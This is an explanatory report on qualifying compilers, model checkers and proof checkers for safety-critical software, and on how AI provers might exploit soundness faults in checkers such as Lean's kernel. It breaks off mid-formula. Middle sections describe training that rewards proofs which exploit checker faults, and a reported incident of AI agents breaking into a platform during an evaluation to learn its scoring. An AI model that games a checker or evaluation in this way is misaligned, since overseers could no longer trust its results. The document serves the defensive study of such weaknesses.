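*CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) reports how the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified the CompCert compiler. MTU builds diesel engines for the emergency generators that power a nuclear plant's reactor cooling systems if the electrical grid fails. The engine's control software has to comply with both IEC 61508 and the nuclear standard IEC 60880.

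CompCert translates a C program in 20 passes. Its developers proved in Coq that the front end and back end preserve the program's meaning, so the compiled program does only what the source program allows. The proof has 100,000 lines and took six person-years, at least 24 times the effort of Alt-Ergo's qualification. It covers all programs, not just the cases in a suite of 600 tests.

The proof still left gaps, which MTU had to fill by other means:

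| Outside the proof | What MTU used |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing, done by the standard compiler gcc | A test suite, plus coding rules that restrict programmers to the features it tests |
| Some parts of reading the source code | A public validation suite |
| Source code with undefined behaviour, such as writing past the end of an array | Astrée, an analyser that can prove the absence of such errors |
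| Assembling and linking, also done by gcc | Valex, a tool that compares the finished program with CompCert's assembly code |

The C standard lets a compiler do anything with code whose behaviour is undefined. A compiler that has been proved correct can therefore turn a faulty C program into dangerous machine code without violating its proof.

MTU also had to qualify Astrée and Valex. It used the same strategy for all its critical tools, combining evidence of a structured development process, experience from use, and validation. For CompCert, the mathematical proof strengthened this case but did not replace it.

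MTU gained some performance too. It had run its previous compiler without optimisation, partly to avoid compiler errors, and with CompCert it felt able to switch optimisation on. The worst-case load on the processor fell by about 28 per cent. (Some of the paper's authors work for AbsInt, which sells CompCert, and others for MTU.)

According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), CompCert was qualified at the start of 2026 for a new computer on the ATR 42 and 72 airliners. AbsInt says this is the first time applicants can claim credit for using a compiler in critical avionics software under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330. A team that has formally verified its source code can skip some tests of the machine code.

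In 2015 Cofer told researchers that a qualified compiler "does not buy you much". The ATR case suggests the benefit is larger for teams that also prove properties of their source code, because a trusted compiler lets them rely on those proofs for the machine code too. The case is also a publicly acknowledged use of DO-333 in avionics, and Moy could find none in 2017.

A proof of the tool, like Alt-Ergo's package, has to be partly redone when the tool changes. MTU avoids this for gcc by using Valex to check what the assembler and linker produce. Nobody has proved these two tools correct, and nobody needs to as long as Valex checks their output each time.

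### A certificate for every result

The same idea works for provers if a small qualified program checks the certificate that an unqualified prover returns with each answer. *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, by Mebsout and Tinelli, takes this approach with model checkers, applying the de Bruijn criterion, the principle behind Lean's small kernel. The approach moves the burden of qualification "from a complex tool, the model checker, to a much simpler one".

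Model checkers have always been able to back up a reported violation by printing the sequence of events that leads to it. An answer that there is no violation is much harder to back up, because it concerns every possible sequence. Mebsout and Tinelli's certificate for that answer is a pair (*k*, φ), where *k* is a positive whole number and φ is a property of the system's states.

Let *P* be the safety property and let *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on be successive states. *I*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) means that *x*<sub>0</sub> is a possible starting state, and *T*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>) means that the system can move from *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>1</sub> in one step. The certificate is valid if three conditions hold:

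- **Base:** *I*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) ∧ *T*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*x*<sub>*i*−2</sub>, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>) ⟹ φ(*x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>), for every *i* from 1 to *k*
- **Step:** *T*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*x*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *x*<sub>*k*</sub>) ∧ φ(*x*<sub>0</sub>) ∧ … ∧ φ(*x*<sub>*k*−1</sub>) ⟹ φ(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>)
- **Implication:** φ(*x*) ⟹ *P*(*x*)

The base condition requires φ to hold in the first *k* states of every run. The step condition requires that whenever φ holds in *k* consecutive states, it also holds in the next one. Together they guarantee that φ always holds, so by the implication condition *P* always holds too. A property that meets the base and step conditions is called *k*-inductive. The earlier proof about the capped speed is a certificate of this kind, where *k* is 1 and both φ and *P* are "*s* is at most 10".

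Mebsout and Tinelli illustrate the method with a small component written in Lustre, a language for control software. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and one output, *c*. The output starts at 1, and at every later step it becomes the larger of its previous value and *a* + *b*. The safety property *P* is that *c* is positive whenever *a* and *b* are both positive.

The certificate (1, *P*) is enough here, with *P* serving as its own φ:

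- **Base:** at the start *c* is 1, which is positive, so *P* holds.
- **Step:** suppose the next inputs are both positive. Then their sum is positive, and the next *c* is at least that sum, so it is positive as well. If the next inputs are not both positive, *P* requires nothing of *c*.
- **Implication:** φ and *P* are the same, so this is immediate.

Suppose that a faulty or dishonest prover submits the same certificate for a component that takes the *smaller* of the two values. A state with *a* = −3, *b* = 0 and *c* = −3 satisfies *P* because the inputs are not both positive. If the next inputs are both 1, the new *c* is the smaller of −3 and 2, which is −3, and this violates *P*. The step condition fails, so a sound checker rejects the certificate regardless of the prover's reputation.

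Often *P* cannot serve as its own φ. For example, *P* might be "the counter is not 7" for a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2. The step condition fails because 5 satisfies *P* and the next value is 7. Raising *k* does not help, because all the odd numbers before 5 satisfy *P* too. The prover has to find a stronger property, such as "the counter is even". This holds at the start, adding 2 preserves it, and no even number is 7. Finding the right φ may take a lot of search, but checking it here takes only these three short steps.

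Kind 2's search methods produce such pairs fairly naturally. One tries to show that *P* is *k*-inductive by itself, so its certificate is (*k*, *P*). Another adds facts until they and *P* together are 1-inductive. Kind 2 can merge the certificates from several methods by joining their properties with "and" and taking the largest *k*.

### From Kind 2 to the LFSC checker

Kind 2 writes the three conditions as a script for an SMT solver, CVC4. If CVC4 confirms them, users don't have to trust Kind 2's search, but they do have to trust CVC4, which is itself large and complicated. Mebsout and Tinelli therefore have CVC4 produce a proof of each condition. They combine these into one proof in a language called LFSC and pass it to the LFSC checker.

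This checker takes both the proof and the rules of inference as input. One simple rule derives *t*<sub>1</sub> = *t*<sub>3</sub> from *t*<sub>1</sub> = *t*<sub>2</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> = *t*<sub>3</sub>. When a proof uses this rule, the checker confirms that both premises are present and share the same middle term. Some rules also come with small programs that compute part of the result. Tinelli reported in 2015 that the checker had about 3,500 lines of C++. A year later, Mebsout and Tinelli reported 5,300 lines, plus 444 lines of rules.

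Tinelli's preliminary timings, in seconds, cover both easy and hard cases. The last column is the time an SMT solver took to confirm the three conditions, so it excludes the LFSC checker's time.

| Model | *k* | Proving the property | Producing the certificate | Checking the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add_two (the example above) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| active-standby | 1 | 7.88 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
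| triangle_peg_impossible | 9 | 7.47 | 20.17 | 5.70 |
| WBS | 26 | 806 | 866 | 2,036 |
| Leader_Selection | 41 | 1,247 | 1,026 | 4,049 |
| Pilot_Flying | 52 | 3,342 | 5,581 | 10,628 |

For active-standby, checking took about a tenth as long as proving. For the three hardest models, it took 2.5 to 3.25 times as long as proving, and for Pilot_Flying it took almost three hours. So checking is not always easier than proving, at least for certificates of this kind. One reason is that the base condition requires *k* separate checks, and each takes longer as *k* grows, so the total work increases roughly with the square of *k*.

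Mebsout and Tinelli reduced this overhead by simplifying certificates before checking them. In one case they lowered *k* from 36 to 2, and in another they removed 236 of 243 supporting facts. They then ran the whole chain on a larger set of models. For about 80 per cent of these, Kind 2 generated a proof of the safety property that the LFSC checker accepted. The whole process generally took at most ten times as long as proving the property alone.

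That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the test included only models that Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. At 2015 speeds, the three hardest models in the table would have been excluded. Most of the failures happened because CVC4 could not yet produce proofs for all of its reasoning.

Still, the result was better than Tinelli had expected. In the abstract of his 2015 talk, *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, he called complete reliance on certificates "not realistic", citing the work of adapting a model checker to produce them and problems of scale. Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* documentation now presents certificates, with the LFSC checker to validate them, as a regular feature of the tool.

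### What people must still trust

A certificate for the three conditions applies to the formulas *I*, *T* and *P*, which Kind 2 produces from the engineer's Lustre program. If Kind 2 translates the program wrongly, the certificate can be valid even though the program is unsafe.

Mebsout and Tinelli deal with this by translating the program twice, once with Kind 2 and once with JKind. JKind is a Lustre model checker from Rockwell Collins, written by a different team in a different programming language. Kind 2 combines the two translations into one system that feeds them the same inputs, and tries to prove that *P* is true in one translation exactly when it is true in the other. This is again a safety property, so it gets its own certificate, which the LFSC checker also verifies.

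Proving that the translations agree can take longer than proving the safety property. For a model of a microwave oven, Tinelli reports that Kind 2 proved the safety property in 2.6 seconds but took 35.7 seconds to prove that the translations agreed. In the larger test, only about 60 per cent of the models got a complete proof that included the translation.

The table compares what people have to trust in each case. It combines Tinelli's lists of assumptions with Mebsout and Tinelli's account of their trusted core.

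| What has to be right | Kind 2 without certificates | Kind 2 with certificates |
|---|---|---|
| The logic itself | Yes | Yes |
| The engineer's model and safety property | Yes | Yes |
| The translation from Lustre | Yes | Only that Kind 2 and JKind do not make the same mistake |
| Kind 2's algorithms and code | Yes | No |
| The SMT solvers | Yes | No |
| The LFSC checker and its rules | No | Yes |
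| The compiler and computer | For Kind 2 and its solvers | For the LFSC checker |

Certificates reduce the code that must be trusted from well over 100,000 lines to fewer than 6,000. They don't help with the top two rows of the table, so a wrong model or a badly chosen safety property is as dangerous as before.

The agreement between Kind 2 and JKind is also weaker evidence than the rest of the chain. Kind 2's predecessor inspired JKind, and both teams could have misread the same passage of the Lustre language definition. Mebsout and Tinelli accept that the comparison does not guarantee a correct translation. The solver, CVC4, and the checker, LFSC, could also share an error, such as a misunderstood rule of arithmetic, because Tinelli helped lead the development of both. DO-330 warns against such shared errors when one tool checks another.

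A more immediate problem was a rule called trust_f, which lets a proof conclude any formula. CVC4 used it wherever its developers had not yet written the code to produce a real proof, and they intended to phase it out. While the rule is in the file, the LFSC checker can work perfectly and still accept a false claim. A prover trained to get its proofs accepted might learn to use trust_f for everything, not just to fill gaps. Whoever qualifies a checker of this type must therefore review the 444 lines of rules as carefully as the program, and keep both under configuration control.

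### Checkers for SAT and SMT solvers

Much of automated proof ends with a call to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. If such values exist, the solver returns them, and anyone can check them by substitution. If none exist, the solver has to supply a proof of that.

Many of these proofs are built from a single rule, resolution. Suppose a formula requires "*p* or *q*", "not *p* or *q*", and "not *q*". Whether *p* is true or false, the first two statements imply *q*. This contradicts "not *q*", so the formula cannot be true. A real proof may contain billions of such steps, but the checker only has to confirm them one at a time.

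Certificates are most developed in SAT solving. The annual SAT Competition expects solvers to prove their claims that a formula cannot be true, usually in a format called DRAT. Each line of a DRAT proof adds a statement or deletes an old one. The checker has to do some searching to justify each added statement, which makes it slower and more complicated. A later format, LRAT, includes hints about where to look. An untrusted program can convert DRAT into LRAT, and a much simpler checker can then follow the hints. If a hint is wrong, the checker rejects the proof.

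SMT solvers are harder to check because each kind of data they handle needs its own rules. CVC4's successor, cvc5, can write proofs in LFSC and in another format, Alethe, which has a separate checker called Carcara. Mebsout and Tinelli also describe an approach in which solvers produce detailed certificates for several small checkers that have been proved correct in Coq, so Coq users can import a solver's results without trusting the solver. Tinelli considers this important because theorem provers such as Coq and Isabelle lose the assurance their small kernels provide when they accept a solver's results unchecked.

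### Why certificates suit AI provers

Alt-Ergo's qualification depended on a written description of its inference rules, and a language model that writes proofs has no such rules to describe. Nor could anyone trace its billions of learned parameters to requirements. It may also give a different answer each time, and even at TQL-5 a tool needs to be deterministic. Qualifying an AI prover directly is therefore close to impossible under any of the current schemes. It is also unnecessary if the prover produces certificates that a qualified checker checks, and the developer can then retrain or replace the AI every week without changing the checker.

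AI provers also avoid the main practical difficulty in the Kind 2 work. CVC4's developers had to add proof output to a large program originally designed to give yes-or-no answers, and gaps in that output led to trust_f. An AI system that writes proofs in Lean doesn't need this addition, because the proof is its output.

The checker's small size also makes a stricter grade practical. TQL-3 requires source code verification, which is realistic for 6,000 lines but a very large job for 250,000. Alt-Ergo's 10,000 lines took two to three person-months, though that work did not cover everything TQL-3 requires. A regulator could pay for the work once and spread the cost over every developer who uses the checker.

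Sharing a checker also gives people more chances to find its faults. A single false acceptance shows that the checker is unsound, even if it occurs in a project that has nothing to do with safety, and there are many more chances to find one when thousands of mathematicians and engineers use the checker every day than when a single company keeps it to itself. Somebody still has to notice the false acceptance, which is much more likely when the conclusion is absurd than when it is wrong but plausible.

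### Where certificates fall short

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a long-standing question about colouring the whole numbers, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. People have checked proofs of this size, but a regulator who wanted to check one independently would need a supercomputer or a lot of time.

Whether slow checking matters depends on how soon the result is needed. Three hours is a trivial delay for a flight-control program that will be in service for decades. But a three-hour check would be useless under the proposals that require a checker to accept a proof before each action an AI system takes, if the system had to close a valve within a second.

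Some true claims have no short proof under a given set of rules. The standard example is that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that the length of any resolution proof of this claim grows exponentially with *n*. The claim does have short proofs if a proof may also introduce new definitions, as DRAT allows. Stronger rules can therefore make short proofs possible for some claims, but each added rule makes the checker harder to qualify. Properties of neural networks often have the same problem, since a certificate may have to cover a huge number of separate cases.

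Other claims, such as a judge model's verdict that a plan is "unlikely to cause serious harm", cannot have a certificate because nobody has stated them formally.

Kind 2 had proved the safety property of every model in the larger test, but about 40 per cent of the models had no complete certificate. A regulator who required certificates would have rejected all of those. Making exceptions for them would mean trusting the unqualified prover where nobody can check its result, and would give developers less reason to produce certificates.

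Tinelli's 2015 abstract suggests a compromise of formally verifying some components of a tool and having the others produce proofs. MTU's compiler chain already works much like this. CompCert's main passes have been proved correct, and Valex checks each program that gcc assembles. Nobody can yet prove a language model correct, so an AI prover has to produce proofs that can be checked. If a proof is too large to check, the prover has to find a shorter one or break the claim into parts that a checker can handle.

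## Proofs written to exploit faults in the checker

All three standards rest on the assumption that a tool's errors are accidental and that its users want to find them. For example, a compiler's programmer overlooks a case, an engineer's code triggers it, and the engineer reports the fault because nobody gains from a faulty brake controller.

The usual treatment of known faults, which is to list them for users, makes sense only if users want to avoid them. An engineer who reads that a compiler mishandles one kind of loop will stop writing that kind of loop, but someone who wants a false claim accepted can use a checker's list of known bugs to choose which one to exploit.

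### How training can reward an exploit

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task many times and adjusting it to make successful attempts more likely. Lean suits this method because its kernel can check any number of attempts without human help.

Suppose each attempt at a theorem has probability *a* of producing a valid proof and probability *b* of producing an invalid one that the kernel accepts because of a fault. Because the kernel accepts both, they earn the same reward, and invalid proofs make up a share *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the rewarded proofs. If one attempt in a million produces a valid proof and one in 100,000 produces an invalid one that the kernel accepts, that share is 10/11. If the theorem is false, *a* is zero and training rewards only invalid proofs.

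This can happen without the model intending to deceive. The argument requires only that *b* is greater than zero, so that the search finds the fault at least once and training can build on it.

The 2026 LessWrong forum post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* applies this worry to Lean. In it, two specialists in Lean and formal methods, who sign as Max and Thomas, argue that AI agents will learn to hack a proof checker if they must get past it during training. They point to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

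Max suspects that something similar may already have happened with Lean, and that some of the kernel faults OpenAI reported in the summer came to light this way, but he offers no evidence. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, calls the concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless somebody had asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. Breitner can judge only by what people have published, and AI companies don't publish most of their training runs. So although the faults are well documented, the danger that AI will exploit them unasked is still an inference from how training works.

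### The faults of summer 2026

According to Breitner, people found very few soundness faults in Lean for many years. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and a short spike in discovered faults followed in the Lean kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

Part of Lean's exposure comes from metaprogramming. A Lean file can contain programs that help build the proof, and Lean runs them while it processes the file, so anyone who submits a proof can also run code on the recipient's machine. For proofs whose author might be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which builds the submitted files in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and exports the finished proof as plain data for a separate check.

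On 22 July the developers released a fix for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel must reject any definition that mentions a variable that hasn't been introduced, like the *x* in "*x* is even" when nobody has specified what *x* is. It did so for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from the rest of a proof. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use this gap to get any statement accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) treats the fault as minor, because such a program already has more direct ways to cheat. These release notes don't give the date of Hulin's report, so the time to repair is unknown.

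The second fault attracted far more attention. Mathematicians have suspected for nearly a century that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. This is the Collatz conjecture. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean file that appeared to disprove it, and the kernel accepted the file. So did nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated fault of its own.

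de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the error. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect. The kernel rewrites certain complicated data types into simpler ones, and some parts of the original dropped out in the rewriting before anything had checked them. De Moura calls this a programming mistake and says Lean's logic is unaffected. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), this fault could be exploited even through comparator.

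The wager's view is that Kumar knew that his proof exploited a fault in the checker. By its account, he used the fault to help launch a company whose own checker comes with a proof of correctness, and anyone who reviewed the file, including Anthropic's Claude, could see that the proof was a cheat.

Lean's developers then got help from Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, who searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August the search had led to six more repairs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three of these as fixes for soundness faults and one as a fix for a possible soundness fault. The problems fixed by the other two are not known to threaten soundness.

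| Soundness fault | Found by | Repair released | Affected users of comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check for stray variables in opaque definitions | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 July | No |
| Parts of rewritten data types escaped checking | Kumar, with AI assistance | 28 July | Yes |
| Error in the system that divides Lean code into modules | Selsam, with OpenAI's system | 10 August | No |
| Failure to recognise some expressions that may stand for the type of all propositions | Selsam, with OpenAI's system | 10 August | Yes |
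| Clash between a user's names and the kernel's internal ones | Selsam, with OpenAI's system | 10 August | No |

De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about a search for soundness faults in the kernel. In October he wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are "very effective at finding vulnerabilities" in Lean's software, including the kernel.

People can also reach a false theorem without exploiting a fault in the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found a fault outside the kernel while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, and used it for a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that a function that extracts parts of a text gave one answer by its logical definition and another when compiled. Lean's developers merged a first repair about three hours after the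 report and completed the work after five days. A reader who checked Lean's list of the proof's axioms would have caught the joke, because the list included one that amounts to trusting the compiler.

### What a clean record is worth

Before July 2026, Lean's record looked like an excellent case for increased confidence from use, the first of ISO 26262's four methods. A simple formula shows how much such a record can support.

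Let *p* be the probability that the checker fails on any one use, and suppose the uses are independent. The probability of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident of an upper limit on *p*, we look for the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 uses without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the checker fails on fewer than one use in 1,000. (EL-Sayed's calculation of failure-free running time works the same way.)

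The bound holds only if future uses resemble past ones. Suppose the checker has a fault that an ordinary proof triggers once in a billion times. There is a 99.9997 per cent chance that 3,000 ordinary proofs will not trigger it, so the checker's record will almost certainly look the same as a perfect checker's. Someone who knows about the fault can write proofs that trigger it every time, and for those proofs *p* is 1. Raising *n* to three million would tighten the bound for ordinary users to one in a million but would not change the attacker's chance of success.

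The Collatz fault is an even clearer case because Lean's front end, which translates what a person types into the kernel's language, rejects the malformed definition. Only a program that passed input directly to the kernel could reach the fault, so years of proofs typed in the normal way provided no evidence about it.

It is also doubtful that the runs are independent. When thousands of people rebuild a library every day, the kernel mostly rechecks the same proofs, and a deterministic checker will return the same results.

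Calling a checker's record "failure-free" assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. Max and Thomas have bet 256 dollars on whether experts would notice one. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and holds up for at least 48 hours while at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it. Thomas expects more faults and more cheating by AI, but he thinks exploits are brittle and experts have many ways to expose them. For example, Lean reports an error at once if somebody writes out the malformed definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code. Both are thinking of proofs that claim a famous result. If the checker wrongly accepted a proof about an obscure valve controller, the user would probably record it as another success.

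ISO 26262 accepts a tool's earlier use as evidence only if that use is comparable to the planned one. A regulator can therefore refuse to count a proof checker's record with mathematicians, who were trying to write correct proofs, when the checker will be used on the output of a search that is rewarded whenever a proof is accepted.

### What tests would have caught

Tests based on requirements would have done better on some of these faults. Hulin's would have been the easiest to catch, because the requirement is short (no definition may mention a variable that nothing introduces) and applies to every kind of definition. A tester who wrote one test for each kind would have found the one that failed, and at TQL-4 this test should exist.

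The Collatz fault is harder to test for. The kernel did check that definitions were well formed, and missed only some parts of certain types that it rewrites. Thinking of the right test requires knowing about this rewriting, which is part of the kernel's internal design, and asking what gets lost in it. A reviewer of the source code at TQL-3 might have spotted the gap, though this is less certain than with a forgotten premise in an induction rule.

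Tests for a checker under attack also have to bypass everything an attacker could bypass. If a tester working at TQL-5 had typed the malformed definition into Lean, the front end would have rejected it, and the tester would have recorded a pass for a kernel that never received the definition.

Robustness tests would have had a good chance of catching the Trail of Bits fault, because it appeared only at an extreme value. But when faults depend on combinations of features, there are soon too many combinations for any test plan to cover. A kernel with 50 features has 1,225 pairs of features and 19,600 groups of three. An AI search needs only one combination that works, and it can explore them for weeks.

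The developers have since added tests to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers, for the Collatz fault and a related case. These tests will catch the fault if it returns and expose the same mistake in other checkers, but passing them is weak evidence that a checker has no other faults.

### Frozen tools and urgent patches

Qualification evidence covers one exact version of a tool, so every change requires more qualification work. If one engineer had started qualifying Lean in mid-July and worked as fast as the team that qualified Alt-Ergo, the work would have finished in mid-September at the earliest. By then the developers had announced repairs for five soundness faults, and the newly qualified version would have lacked those repairs.

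In ordinary engineering, a team can keep a tool with a known fault if it shows that its own work never touches the faulty part. That would be easy for the Collatz fault, since engineers who type their proofs through the front end can't trigger it. The argument fails when whoever writes the proof is looking for a fault to exploit, because a contradiction in a rarely used part of the kernel is enough to prove any statement, including one about valves.

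A checker that screens a powerful AI system's outputs before they are used therefore needs patches within hours, and even that may be too slow. Lean's developers patched the fault an hour after Gopinathan reported it, but by then Kumar's file had been public for three days, and anyone could have copied the method.

Constant updating also causes problems. Lean 4.33.0 brought 208 changes, some of which will break existing proofs, according to its release notes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small test by a website that had published 26 machine-checked Lean files. Two no longer compiled under the newest release, although six kernels accepted all 26. A regulator who always moved to the latest version would sometimes reject sound proofs because the language had changed.

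Lean's two July releases were much easier to adopt because each contained a single fix. A regulator could ask for similar patches to whichever version it had qualified, and defer all other changes until the next full qualification.

### Accepting a patch without starting again

Most of the summer's repairs made the kernel stricter. A patch that only adds a check can't introduce a new false acceptance, because the patched version accepts nothing that the old one rejected. The existing evidence of soundness therefore still applies, and the only new risk is that the checker rejects valid proofs.

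Somebody would still have to confirm that the patch does nothing else. A regulator in a hurry could avoid relying on that confirmation by running both versions and accepting a proof only if both accept it. The qualified version's evidence would still count because every accepted proof has passed that version, and the patched version would block the known exploit. This arrangement is inferred from how the standards work, and none of them describes it. DO-330's conditions for pairing a qualified tool with an unqualified one would apply. Any valid proofs that the old version rejects would still be rejected.

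IEC 61508 suggests an even faster stopgap, since one of its mitigation measures is to restrict which functions of a tool people may use. A regulator could have a small program refuse every proof that contains the vulnerable kind of data type until a patch arrives, though this would delay some honest developers.

Automation can shorten requalification. A team can write its tests once, run them on each release, and have a program record the versions, options and results. This works best when the checker behaves the same on every machine. Until August 2026, the Lean kernel could fail to finish checking a very deeply nested proof on one machine but succeed on another, because its limit depended on how much memory the operating system had set aside for it. Since version 4.33.0, the limit depends only on a setting.

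However, automated tests can't replace all the human work. Every fault in the table had survived whatever tests Lean already had. After each fault is found, someone has to work out why the evidence didn't reveal it and what requirement was missing, and rerunning the old tests won't show either.

### Re-checking proofs already in use

Patching the checker protects people only against future submissions. A system that went into service because of an invalid proof keeps running, so somebody must run every stored proof through the repaired checker. The permanent ledger that Avni and colleagues propose would make those proofs easy to find.

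Most proofs take little computing to check. De Moura reports that one of the checkers now supplied with Lean checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The largest AI-written proofs take far more. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a mathematics blogger's attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the job needed a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Another Lean project exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current approach to external checking does not scale to projects of that size. His team is working on incremental checking and more compact formats for stored proofs.

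A regulator also needs a rule for proofs that fail the second check. The failure might reveal an exploit, or the patch might be too strict. While someone finds out which, the system either stops or keeps running without a valid proof. Stopping is usually the safe choice for a chemical plant, but it may not be for a system that a hospital or a power grid depends on.

### Isolating the checker

After the Collatz affair, some people suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could send the kernel a malformed definition. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can also supply compiled files or alter the computer's memory. To ensure soundness, the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself, in its own process, without relying on another component to prevent them from being built.

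Of the summer's faults listed in the table, three did not affect people who used comparator and two did, which gives a rough measure of how much isolation helps. Isolation is worth having, and a regulator could require it for very little money, but it does not protect against a fault that a proof can trigger as plain data. The sandbox can also fail, and Max and Thomas would like one with its own proof of correctness.

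*Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, makes the more basic complaint that Lean's kernel contains too much. Lawrence Paulson, who writes the blog, created the prover Isabelle and readily admits that it has had soundness faults too. He prefers an older design by Robin Milner, in which the programming language guarantees that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem. The system then doesn't have to store the proof, which Paulson considers a useless burden.

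The Collatz fault supports his case for a small kernel, since it was in the sort of elaborate machinery he would rather keep out. His case against stored proofs is weaker here. Milner's design protects the kernel from mistakes elsewhere in the same program, but hostile code that can alter memory might bypass that protection. Without a stored proof, a regulator who wanted to re-check a result after a patch would also have to run the developer's proof-building code again.

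### Attacking the checker before approving it

Security engineers assume that someone is looking for faults. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, evaluators try to break into the product, and the higher grades require it to resist more capable attackers. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, requires companies to monitor for vulnerabilities and manage those they find. By contrast, none of DO-330's objectives requires anyone to attack a tool.

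In Selsam's search, one AI system found several faults in a few days in a kernel that people had used for years, which suggests what such an objective could achieve. A regulator could require a similar search before approving a checker and after every patch, and set a minimum amount of computing for it.

If the search finds nothing, that is evidence only that the checker withstands attackers no better than the one the regulator used. The most capable attacker may well be the unreleased model whose proofs the checker is meant to check. The regulator would then need the developer's help to run the test, and the developer would gain little from a thorough test.

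Max and Thomas also want soundness faults to get CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Users could then find out quickly that their version was unsafe, and assessors could use the catalogue for the review of known problems that DO-330 already requires. But a public report could also help an AI model exploit the fault. Somebody had publicly reported nanoda's fault shortly before Kumar's file appeared, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Security teams usually keep a report private until a patch is ready. For a checker that decides whether dangerous systems may run, they would have to keep it private until every regulator had installed the patch.

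## Using several checkers, and proving a checker correct

If a proof must pass two checkers, an AI system that has found a fault in one still has to get past the other. A regulator could also ask for a checker with a mathematical proof of its correctness. Lean users can now have both, and the kernel faults of 2026 give some evidence of how much a second checker helps.

### What the standards allow for a second tool

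The three standards treat a second tool differently. Under ISO 26262 it counts as error detection, so a team that runs every proof through a redundant checker can argue for TCL1, which needs no qualification. Each checker would detect the other's errors, so the team could make the same argument for both and qualify neither. Under IEC 61508, using a different tool for the same purpose is a mitigation measure, but the checker stays in class T2.

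Section 11.5 of DO-330 names dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative qualification method, but gives no guidance on how much credit to give them. The Forum for Aeronautical Software considered an information paper on the question. Its members disagreed, decided the topic was beyond the group's scope and dropped it, so Pothon published his own view in 2015.

In that view, two tools that meet the same operational requirements are dissimilar only if their developers have taken measures to keep them from making the same error on the same input. The tools cannot share code such as libraries. Even writing both in the same language may disqualify them, because they would share a compiler. It must be impossible for either tool to alter the other's output. The developers can avoid common errors by having different people build the tools in separate projects, or by using different technical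 approaches. The two teams can work for the same company.

The credit for all this is small. If a tool's results justify dropping another check on level A or B software, Pothon thinks that two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 could replace one at TQL-4. This would suit a prover whose developers kept no records, since TQL-5 does not require any. But at least one tool always needs qualifying, because adding up unqualified tools gives no credit: "n x 0 = 0". (He admits that authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified file-comparison programs in place of a qualified one.)

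Aircraft designers get more credit for redundancy, and may sometimes build two independent systems at level B in place of one at level A. Pothon rejects the parallel with tools, because both of those systems fly, whereas a tool affects only how the software is developed. This argument suits a checker that examines a proof once, before deployment, but it applies poorly to Omohundro's "provable contracts", where a checker would approve each action while the AI system runs. Such a checker is part of the running system's safety equipment, so the rules for airborne software would fit it better than the rules for tools.

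### Independent faults and shared ones

Suppose two checkers each accept one invalid proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both accept the same invalid proof one time in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's wrong acceptances come from faults that both checkers share. Let *m* be the rate at which each checker wrongly accepts invalid proofs and *s* the shared fraction. The chance that both accept an invalid proof is roughly

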